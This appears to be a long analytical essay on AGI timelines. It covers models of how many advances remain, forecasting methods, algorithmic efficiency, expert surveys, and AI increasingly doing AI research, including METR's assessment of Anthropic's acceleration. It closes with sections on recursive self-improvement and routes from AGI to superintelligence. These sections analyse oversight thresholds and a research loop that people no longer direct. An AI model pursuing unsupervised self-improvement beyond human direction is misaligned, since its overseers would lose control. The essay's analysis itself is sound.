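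There is much less evidence that AI can pose good problems. In August Claude found a provable result near the one it had failed to prove, which takes some sense of what is worth pursuing. Zvi Mowshowitz also mentions an OpenAI paper that may build new theory rather than solve an existing problem, but a dispute over what it should have cited makes its originality uncertain. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that mathematicians develop new conjectures, and the taste to choose between them, while struggling with old ones. An AI that solves old conjectures quickly could therefore lead to fewer new ones, unless it can also produce them.

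None of the year's major results replaced a conceptual framework. In June, Jeannot called AI's ability to do this "unproven", and the later proofs don't change that, because people had already stated the questions. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, was already stated in Mathlib in a form that would let a computer check any proof of it. The Einstein test instead requires a theory that changes which questions physicists ask.

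### Wang's argument from mathematics to everything else

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew a much broader conclusion from the Riemann proof. He said the gaps left before AI greatly surpasses humanity in every field "are domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). By plumbing he means infrastructure. If he is right, AI may need no further breakthrough in intelligence.

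In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. These problems demand more intellectual ability than most everyday work, yet the models of the time could not do most jobs. Wang infers that the models lacked knowledge, context and practical skill rather than intelligence. Over the next two years, developers worked on those weaknesses, and models became far better at coding, cybersecurity and general assistance. Wang expects the same pattern in every other field, since the Riemann hypothesis may be the hardest intellectual problem people have ever posed.

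The history partly supports him, but the inference assumes that intellectual difficulty lies on a single scale, so that a system that can solve the hardest problems can also solve easier ones. This is roughly true of people but may not be true of AI. The agent that ran a café in Stockholm bought eggs it had no way to cook. It used an older model than the one behind the Riemann proof, but no mathematical result shows that the newer model would run a café better. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

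Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well. A failed attempt uses only computing time, and a checker can reject a wrong proof without relying on noisy data. A company can therefore run thousands of agents and keep the one success. In biology, an experiment may take weeks and give an ambiguous result, so researchers have to choose experiments carefully.

So far, AI's greatest successes have come in fields that resemble mathematics. In theoretical computer science, AI has produced a series of major results, including Anthropic's claimed proof that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Progress in physics has been mixed. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. No physicist has produced one either, so this is a harsh test,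 and even a promising theory would need experiments to confirm it.

Wang does include experimentation among the remaining gaps. But his distinction between experimentation and intelligence is less clear than it seems, because it takes judgement to decide which experiment would settle a question and how to interpret a confusing result. Know-how is also hard to separate from intelligence. Some of it is in textbooks, but people learn much of it on the job, and a model with fixed weights can't yet do this in a lasting way. The know-how gap may therefore include continual learning, so Wang could be right about what is missing but wrong that no breakthrough is needed.

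The Riemann proof is also evidence of what a person and a model can do together. Alpöge has a doctorate from Princeton and had dreamed of solving the problem since his youth, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". The unit distance result is better evidence of what a model can do alone, because it involved minimal guidance. The most useful evidence for Wang's wider claim would be a model that chose its own question in biology or physics and made a surprising prediction that experiments then confirmed.

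## Estimating how many advances remain and how fast they come

Alexandr Wang thinks no breakthrough in intelligence is missing, Khoja and Hiscott count one, and Hassabis expects several. These counts alone don't determine when AGI would arrive, because three advances could come within a year if many teams were close to all of them, while a single hard one could take decades.

### A simple model of the wait

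Suppose AGI needs N more advances, researchers have to make them one after another, and each arrives at random at an average rate of r a year. The mean wait is N/r years, and the chance of having all N within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−rt) × [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(N−1)/(N−1)!]

Nobody knows N or r, so this is an illustration, not a forecast. The table shows what happens if a team working on one problem averages one advance every two years (r = 0.5), and if that rate doubles.

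| Advances needed | Order | Rate (a year) | Mean wait (years) | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.5 | 2 | 78% |
| 3 | One after another | 0.5 | 6 | 19% |
| 3 | All at once | 0.5 each | 3.7 | 47% |
| 3 | One after another | 1 | 3 | 58% |

Going from one missing advance to three cuts the chance of reaching AGI soon by about three quarters, but doubling the rate of advances restores most of it. So two people who agree that three advances are missing can still disagree about whether AGI is close if they expect different rates.

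The 47 per cent for parallel work assumes three teams, each as productive as the single team in the other rows. If one team split its effort between the three problems, and moved people to the remaining ones whenever it solved one, the chance would fall back to 19 per cent, so working in parallel helps in this model only because more people are working.

Some advances also can't be made in parallel. Training a model to reason by reinforcement learning requires a base model that sometimes reaches the right answer, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. Others, such as better video perception and continual learning, may not depend on each other.

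### How often advances arrive

80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, roughly estimates that new "drivers" of progress, such as reasoning models, have appeared every one or two years, and more fundamental advances, such as the transformer, about every ten. In the simple model, the chance of at least one more advance within four years is 86 per cent if they come every two years but only 33 per cent if they come every ten, so the size of the missing advance can matter as much as the number.

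The ten-year figure is very uncertain because the article names only two cases, the transformer and deep learning. If two advances arrived at random over 20 years, the true average gap between advances could plausibly be anything from about three years to about 80.

Both rates also count advances of any kind, whereas AGI may need particular ones. Larger pretraining runs, reasoning, longer thinking time and better scaffolds all improved models greatly, but none gave them lasting memory. If continual learning were the only missing advance, Khoja's odds of 50 per cent by the end of 2028 and 80 per cent by the end of 2030 would imply a rate of 0.2 to 0.3 a year for that advance, about half the rate at which drivers of any kind appear.

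80,000 Hours argues that new sources of progress tend to appear when the field needs them, because researchers notice when one is running out and start looking for another. This is plausible for the switch from larger pretraining runs to reasoning models in 2024, but less convincing for continual learning, which researchers have worked on for decades.

The rate can change too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a standard economic model of research in which technology grows at the rate

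g = δR^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of AI technology, R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ were 0.5, doubling the pace would take four times as much research. The exponent β reflects ideas getting harder to find. For example, researchers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and then they need a different improvement. A steady rate of progress therefore needs a growing research effort, which the industry has supplied by hiring people and buying chips, and now also by using AI.

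### Earlier attempts at a formal forecast

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research group, built a model to estimate the number of missing advances directly. According to *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, the model assumes that AI progresses by accumulating insights, or "fundamental advances in our understanding". The group listed past insights at least as important as the LSTM, a neural network design that was standard for language before the transformer, and fitted a straight line to their number since 1945. The user either guesses what fraction of the necessary insights researchers have already found or uses a probability distribution over that fraction.

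The estimated wait depends mostly on the guess about what fraction of the necessary insights researchers have already found. If insights arrive at a steady rate and the first fraction f took T years, the rest will take T(1 − f)/f years. After 80 years of work, that means another 80 years if researchers have found half the insights, about nine if they have found 90 per cent, and about four if they have found 95 per cent. We can't tell which fraction is right from the history of past insights.

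Epoch AI included the model in a review of forecasts available in late 2022. With the built-in distribution, which allows for a very large number of missing insights, the model gave an 8 per cent chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2050 and a median date after the year 3000. Epoch also questioned the model's straight-line trend, because the easiest insights may already be gone, which would slow discovery, or growing investment may speed it up. Epoch's staff gave the model a weight of 0.03 out of 1 when they combined five such models.

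Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, avoided listing insights altogether. In this 2021 report he imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much effort went into the field and that AGI had not arrived. Each year counts as a trial that might have succeeded. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/X, then after n failed years the chance of success within the next m years is

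m / (X + n + m − 1)

in the version he favours. Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for this kind of problem, sets X at 2. After 64 failed years, it gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. Davidson considered a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year absurdly high. He compared AGI with other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build, and chose a value of 1/300. That lowers the answer to 4 per cent.

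He also ran versions in which a trial was a fixed percentage increase in total research effort or in computing power. Both inputs were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 contained many more trials and the chance rose. His combined estimate was 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

The first-year chance largely determines the result, and it is hard to interpret. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the method posted on LessWrong, denied that AI research ever had a clear-cut first trial and called the approach "useless". Davidson meant his figure as a starting point to be adjusted in light of other evidence, so that criticism is too harsh. But the method leaves out nearly everything people now argue about. The calendar-year formula gave AGI a 1 in 364 chance of arriving in 2021 and gives 1 in 370 for 2027, because the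 only information it uses from the intervening years is that AGI did not arrive.

Davidson also tried a version in which AGI requires several goals, achieved together or in sequence. This lowered the chance of success in the first decades of research but hardly changed the estimate for 2036, because he made no assumption about how many goals researchers had already achieved by 2020. The need for several advances is therefore not in itself a reason to expect AGI late, since the timing depends on how many are still missing.

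Most recent forecasts have moved away from both methods. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a different tradition that began with comparisons between computers and the brain. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used this kind of comparison to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computing it would take to train a system comparable to the brain, and gave a median of 2050. Later models added the effect of AI on research.

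Forecasters now also extrapolate from measured performance. 80,000 Hours notes that the best models complete tasks of about three hours 80 per cent of the time on METR's tests. If that length keeps doubling every four months, models will manage month-long tasks in 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It puts current uplift at about 2, though the true figure could be as low as 1.04, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. The result depends heavily on this starting value, which is hard to measure. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would delay the forecast by nearly five doublings.

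These newer methods use far more evidence, but they do not count missing advances. They assume that whatever sustained the trend will continue. That assumption fails if the usual approaches don't solve a problem such as continual learning, but it can also be too cautious. The 80,000 Hours article predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. Models had already saturated the benchmark by September 2026.

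Epoch's review suggested that the choice of method partly hides a disagreement about how many advances remain. Models based on computing trends gave earlier dates for AGI than models based on historical frequencies. The very late dates from the historical models probably correspond to futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs.

### What large and small advances contributed

The history of language models offers some evidence on whether progress comes from a few large advances or many small ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch, analysed more than 200 evaluations published between 2012 and 2023. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. This made training about 22,000 times more efficient over the whole period. Ho and colleagues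 estimated that the transformer was equivalent to almost two years of this progress, and Chinchilla scaling, a better way of dividing computing between model size and data, to 8 to 16 months.

That suggests many contributions of moderate size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training small models with the improvements undone. They changed one component at a time, such as how a transformer represents word order, and measured how much more computing the model needed. Most components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, predicted a reduction by a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together achieved only a factor of 7.9.

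The rest of the gain appeared only at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these curves to 2023 training budgets gave the following breakdown.

| Source of the gain | Efficiency multiplier in 2023 |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
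| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 |
| All the smaller improvements together | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the total gain, and the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been "punctuated", with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture, and that future progress may also depend on new architectures.

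The breakdown relies on a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model. A small error in the LSTM's curve would therefore change the figure of 352 considerably. Ho's total is also 6.5 times larger, a gap that better data or many untested improvements might explain. However, Ho has largely accepted the paper's main point that some gains grow with scale, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

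This makes it hard to infer the rate of new ideas from a smooth curve. If a company trained the same modern type of transformer every year and increased only the computing power, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63 per cent a year, while its advantage over a plainer transformer would stay at a factor of two. The first comparison would show exponential progress even though the company used no new ideas after the first year.

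Estimates of the current pace also vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* later put it at about 1.6 times when data and model size stay fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16 to 60 times for models released between 2023 and 2025. It measured how little training compute a newer model needs to match an older one, including improvements made after pretraining. Matching an existing model may be much easier than building the first model with those abilities, partly because later developers can train on the first model's outputs. The high figure is therefore weak evidence of how fast the best models gain abilities that no earlier model had.

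Even an exact figure for efficiency gains would leave out much of what AGI may need. Efficiency measures how much computing a model needs to reach a known level of performance. A method that let a model remember last month's work might not reduce the computing needed for pretraining, and would barely appear in these data. Gundlach and colleagues' analysis also excludes reasoning models, although they cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computing would.

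Small improvements are frequent, but one or two large advances may have produced most of the efficiency gains over 11 years. If AGI needs another advance the size of the transformer, a forecast based on the rate of small improvements would make AGI look much closer than it is.

### Why breakthroughs are often recognised late

An advance whose benefit grows with scale can look unimpressive at first, because large training runs are expensive and researchers normally test new ideas on small models. In Gundlach and colleagues' easiest test, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM was about 2 per cent of the advantage they estimate at 2023 budgets. Some methods might even make a small model worse and a large one better, so researchers using the usual tests would reject them.

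Chinchilla scaling, for example, corrected a mistake that mattered little until models grew. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more data. Their experiments used fairly small models and did not count some of the parameters, and the rule allotted too little to data. It still worked about as well as the correct rule at the scales they had tested. A team at DeepMind corrected it in 2022.

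Other ideas work only after something else improves. 80,000 Hours says that training models to reason by reinforcement learning did not seem to work before 2023, because each step was so unreliable that long chains of reasoning went wrong. Once base models were good enough, a simple version of the method worked. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced many of the results of OpenAI's first reasoning model, spending only about $1 million on computing for the reinforcement learning. The main ideas of deep learning date from the 1970s and 1980s, but they transformed the field only when researchers had far more data and computing power.

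So it is unclear when the simple model should count an advance as made. If publication is enough, an advance that seems to be missing may already exist in a paper that few people have noticed. For instance, one of the proposed methods of continual learning might work well in a much larger model. That advance is still to come if it only counts once there is a convincing large-scale result. Any historical list will also tend to show too few breakthroughs in recent years, because there has not yet been time to show that some of the best recent ideas work.

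### What surveys of experts say

The survey question that bears most closely on how many advances are missing appears in a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) presidential panel on the future of AI research. The survey had 475 respondents, and 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

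This is evidence that most respondents expected N to be at least one, but it doesn't show how much they thought was missing. Someone who expected one modest breakthrough within two years could give the same answer as someone who expected a century of work. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also ambiguous, since reasoning models were only a few months old when the report appeared. Respondents answered before coding agents became widely useful at the end of 2025 and before AI proved major mathematical theorems in 2026. Some might now answer differently, though neither development involved continual learning.

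AI Impacts, a research group, has asked larger samples for dates. In 2022 it wrote to 4,271 people who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 738 (17 per cent) replied. Epoch's summary of the answers puts the median date at 2059. People who expect AGI soon may have been keener to reply, which would make this date too early. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2023, the 2,778 researchers who took part gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The definition was much the same, so the forecast became more than a decade earlier in the year after ChatGPT's release.

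The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. The 2050 date leaves out the 20 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so the experts' figures imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

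The panel answered before GPT-6 Astra appeared and the Riemann hypothesis was proved. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to expect earlier dates in the next survey, but benchmarks are weakest at measuring the long, poorly defined work that many of these occupations involve.

Experts have also predicted some advances too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared an older survey's predictions with what had happened. The median forecast for sorting previously unseen objects into classes was mid-2020, and AI achieved it in 2021. The forecast for handling telephone banking as well as a person was 2022, but in the article's assessment, AI had not yet managed it. Such assessments are partly subjective, since a system may pass a narrow test and still fail with real customers.

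These dates don't show how many advances the experts think are missing. The simple model gives a median wait of 24 years, from 2026 to 2050, for about 12 advances at a rate of one every two years, but also for three advances at a rate of one every nine years. An expert who thinks 12 advances are missing should expect steady, visible progress, whereas one who thinks three are missing might see little sign of AGI until shortly before it arrives. A survey could distinguish these views by asking researchers to name the missing abilities and forecast when each will be achieved.

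## AI systems that do AI research, and the step from AGI to superintelligence

AI systems now do a growing share of the research toward the advances still missing for AGI, and how soon those advances arrive depends partly on who does that research. In the simple model of the wait for AGI, a faster rate of advances offset much of the delay from needing several. The extreme case of AI doing AI research is recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and trains its own successor without human help. Anthropic says its systems can't do this yet.

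### Which parts of the research AI can do

An agent searching for a method of continual learning would first have to propose one, such as a new way to add weights for each task. It would write the training code, train a small model on several tasks in sequence and measure how much the model forgot. Then it would interpret the result and decide whether to refine or drop the idea. A program can score forgetting automatically, so the agent could test hundreds of variants. It is harder to judge whether the score measures the right thing, or whether a method that works in a small model justifies an expensive test in a large one.

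Writing code is the most automated step. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that if each line were as good as before, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and his mathematics was checked by Claude but not by a second person.

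People still review code, and at Anthropic this has become a bottleneck. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. When Anthropic tested this on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai.

Claude can also run experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs would not become 52 times faster.

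In a broader test, Anthropic gave a team of agents the open AI safety problem of how a weak model can best supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant that the strong model performed only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant that it performed as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

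Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51 per cent of these comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent. On another 127 moments, at which the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time.

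Together, the two results suggest that the models' judgement was still worse than the researchers'. If every decision belonged to one of these two groups, Mythos Preview would win half of all comparisons only if people had gone wrong at 68 per cent of the decisions. Anthropic selected the first group because the original choices were poor, so another competent researcher might also do well on it. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence because both models faced the same decisions, although Claude was still the judge.

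Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, according to ratings by its own models, the share of its AI research led by Claude had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised this work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude has taken over, which is doubtful if what remains is mostly choosing research directions.

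OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it and set the company's priorities. The system also still needs considerable help, since OpenAI's agents failed to complete most four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided in October. According to The Indian Express, the company next aims to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment.

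Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress even if it never learns to choose good problems, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and people could direct far more of this work if Claude carried it out. This is a good reason to expect faster progress on the gaps that need only routine work. It is a weaker reason to expect faster progress on continual learning, because many competent experiments may not produce the missing idea. Gundlach and colleagues found that one or two large advances produced most of the past gains in training efficiency, which adds to this doubt.

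### Whether Anthropic's pace has doubled

In November 2026, several outlets reported that outside evaluators had found Anthropic's pace of development had doubled. The newsletter *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026), for example, links to an Associated Press story. The original source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

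METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not ask to use the company's unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion doesn't cover messy tasks.

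The benchmark evidence is also less precise than METR's central estimate of 1.9 suggests. Other reasonable assumptions about the range of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. METR also relied on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

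Anthropic's own estimates were slightly lower. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report published with the model, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 but found no sustained doubling. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. These figures cover different sets of models, so they don't show that the speedup rose from month to month.

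Small differences around 2 matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. The company crosses it when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in its review of Anthropic's risk report, judges in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

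It is also uncertain how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR's rough estimate for October is 80 per cent, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The acceleration is therefore mainly evidence of what people can do with AI assistance, and doesn't show that AI could keep the research going without them.

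### When the loop sustains itself

AI research could accelerate by itself if each improvement in AI made the next one come sooner. Better systems do more research, but new ideas also become harder to find. Tadepalli's research model describes both effects:

g = δR^λ / A^β

As before, R is research output and A is the level of AI technology. The parameter λ determines how much extra research helps, and β determines how much harder new ideas become to find.

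Suppose AI takes over all the research, and research output rises in proportion to the technology, so that R = kA. This could happen if a company that made its models twice as efficient ran twice as many copies on the same chips. The growth rate then becomes

g = δk^λ × A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, because the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty. It slows down if λ is smaller, and stays steady if the two are equal. The table gives an invented example of each case, with the first doubling taking 12 months in all three.

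| Doubling of AI technology | Months needed if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 | Months needed if λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| Third | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Tenth | 3.4 | 41.8 |
| All ten (about a thousandfold) | 70 | 242 |

Even below the threshold, AI would improve about a thousandfold in 20 years. Above it, the same improvement would take less than six years, and the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within eight years, which is impossible. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, explains that physical limits and other frictions normally stop this kind of growth long before it becomes infinite. Nobody knows at what point they would slow AI research.

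Nobody has measured λ and β well enough to tell which side of the threshold AI research is on. Genewein and colleagues point out that the difference between the accelerating and slowing effects is especially hard to measure early on, and that both effects can change later. For example, research breakthroughs could strengthen the acceleration, while obstacles might grow with scale.

A single doubling of the pace, like the one METR estimates, doesn't show that the loop is self-sustaining either. If AI gave researchers a large boost once and then stopped improving, progress would speed up, then gradually slow again as ideas got harder to find. Cotra similarly notes that the boost from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new rate. Better evidence would be a pace that kept rising over several generations of models, with little growth in staff or computing.

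### Limited computing as a brake

Faster thinking doesn't make a training run finish sooner. If a third of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments, automating everything else can at most triple its speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it also explains why code review became a bottleneck when Claude began to write code faster than people could read it.

Cotra uses a simple model to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers if Anthropic's pace has doubled. Capabilities grow through better software and more computing for training. If each supplied half of the old growth, and computing continues to grow at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate, since half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2.

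Better software, in turn, requires researchers and computing for their experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of software progress depends on the square root of each. To make software improve three times as fast with no extra computing for experiments, AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by nine. Doubling the rate would require a multiple of four, so she gives a range of four to nine. Her estimate for today is about ten, because faster progress has already used up some of the easier ideas.

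In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own result, but it is weak confirmation because her result depends so much on the starting figure. The half-and-half version of her model requires only 2.6 times the labour if the true acceleration is 1.3, but 25 times if it is 3. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into their answers.

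The same assumption about experiments also makes the loop harder to sustain. If computing is fixed and research output rises only with the square root of AI labour, progress speeds up only if λ/2 is greater than β. The fast case in the table no longer speeds up, because λ/2 is 0.3 and β is 0.4. Its doubling times would lengthen from 12 months to 12.9 and then 13.8. Progress could still be rapid if companies kept buying chips, but its speed would then depend partly on how many they could get.

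This may be too pessimistic, because better AI could choose more informative experiments, and more efficient software could reduce the computing each experiment needs. But tests on small models could miss an advance that, like the transformer, helps mainly at large scale. METR's tentative forecast of no major obstacles over 12 months also covered computing for experiments, but METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

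Cotra writes that a "naive extrapolation" of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz says that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Both possibilities deserve serious attention, but the two writers are extrapolating from one year of faster progress at one company, and METR could not determine closely how much faster it was. They also assume that AI will take over choosing research directions, where the published evidence is weakest.

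### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues ask what could happen after AGI. They define AGI as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, a lower standard than Hassabis or Hendrycks and colleagues use. By their definition, artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of human experts in virtually every field. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

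The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology. If they could use anything they could invent, they might build an ASI to solve the problem, and no machine could be sure of beating them. AlphaGo and AlphaFold don't qualify as ASI, however good they are, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

The paper describes four routes from AGI to ASI, which could operate at the same time:

- scaling, in which companies give AGI far more computing
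- paradigm shifts, in which researchers find a better kind of AI
- collectives, in which large numbers of agents work together
- recursive improvement, in which AI does the research that improves AI

Scaling is the clearest route that needs no new scientific advance, provided that more computing keeps producing better results. Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast the available computing might grow. Each year, hardware improvements provide about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms let the same computing do about three times as much. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to ten. After ten years at that rate, a company could run ten billion copies of an AI for every one it can run today.

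They also estimate that if spending stopped growing, hardware and algorithms together would still make a fixed AI workload at least four times cheaper each year. A workload that costs $1 billion today would then cost less than $1,000 in ten years. But the estimate for algorithms, a factor of three each year, assumes that past gains came mostly from many small improvements. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that a few large ones mattered more, sustaining that rate might depend on another large advance.

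A collective of AGIs might not need a new advance either. People can copy a digital system exactly, including its memory, so a company with one competent AGI could have a million as soon as it had enough chips. The copies could also share what they learned much faster than people can. But a million copies of an AGI with the abilities of a median person would not necessarily outdo a research institute. That would depend on how well they coordinated and whether some had expert skills.

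A paradigm shift is by definition a new scientific advance. Recursive improvement might not need people to make one, but it works only if AI can make advances itself. DeepMind defines AGI by comparison with the median person, who can't do frontier AI research, so a system could meet that definition and still be unable to do such research. But Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, and today's models already are at some kinds of coding. Whether the first AGI could start recursive improvement would depend on whether it was good at AI research, including choosing which problems to work on.

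Several barriers could slow these routes. Scaling would be hard to sustain if each further gain in ability required a much larger increase in computing, or if companies could no longer pay for more chips and power. Developers may also run out of good training data, though Genewein and colleagues think AI could generate more by acting in simulations and in the real world. They think current methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade.

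Another possible obstacle, which the paper calls the abstraction barrier, is that AI may be unable to form new abstract concepts. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, argues that people develop compact, abstract ideas because they can take in and pass on information only slowly. A computer that can process whole books in seconds has less need to simplify, so it may never learn to form such ideas. Training on human writing gives models many of our existing concepts, but it is unclear whether they could invent equally useful new ones. If they couldn't, adding more computing power or running more copies of the models might not help, and ASI would need a paradigm shift.

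All four routes start from AGI, so a delay in any advance still needed for AGI would also delay ASI. Continual learning could matter more after AGI than before it. If one copy of an AI learned a profession on the job and retained the skill in its weights, a company could give every other copy that skill without training each one separately.

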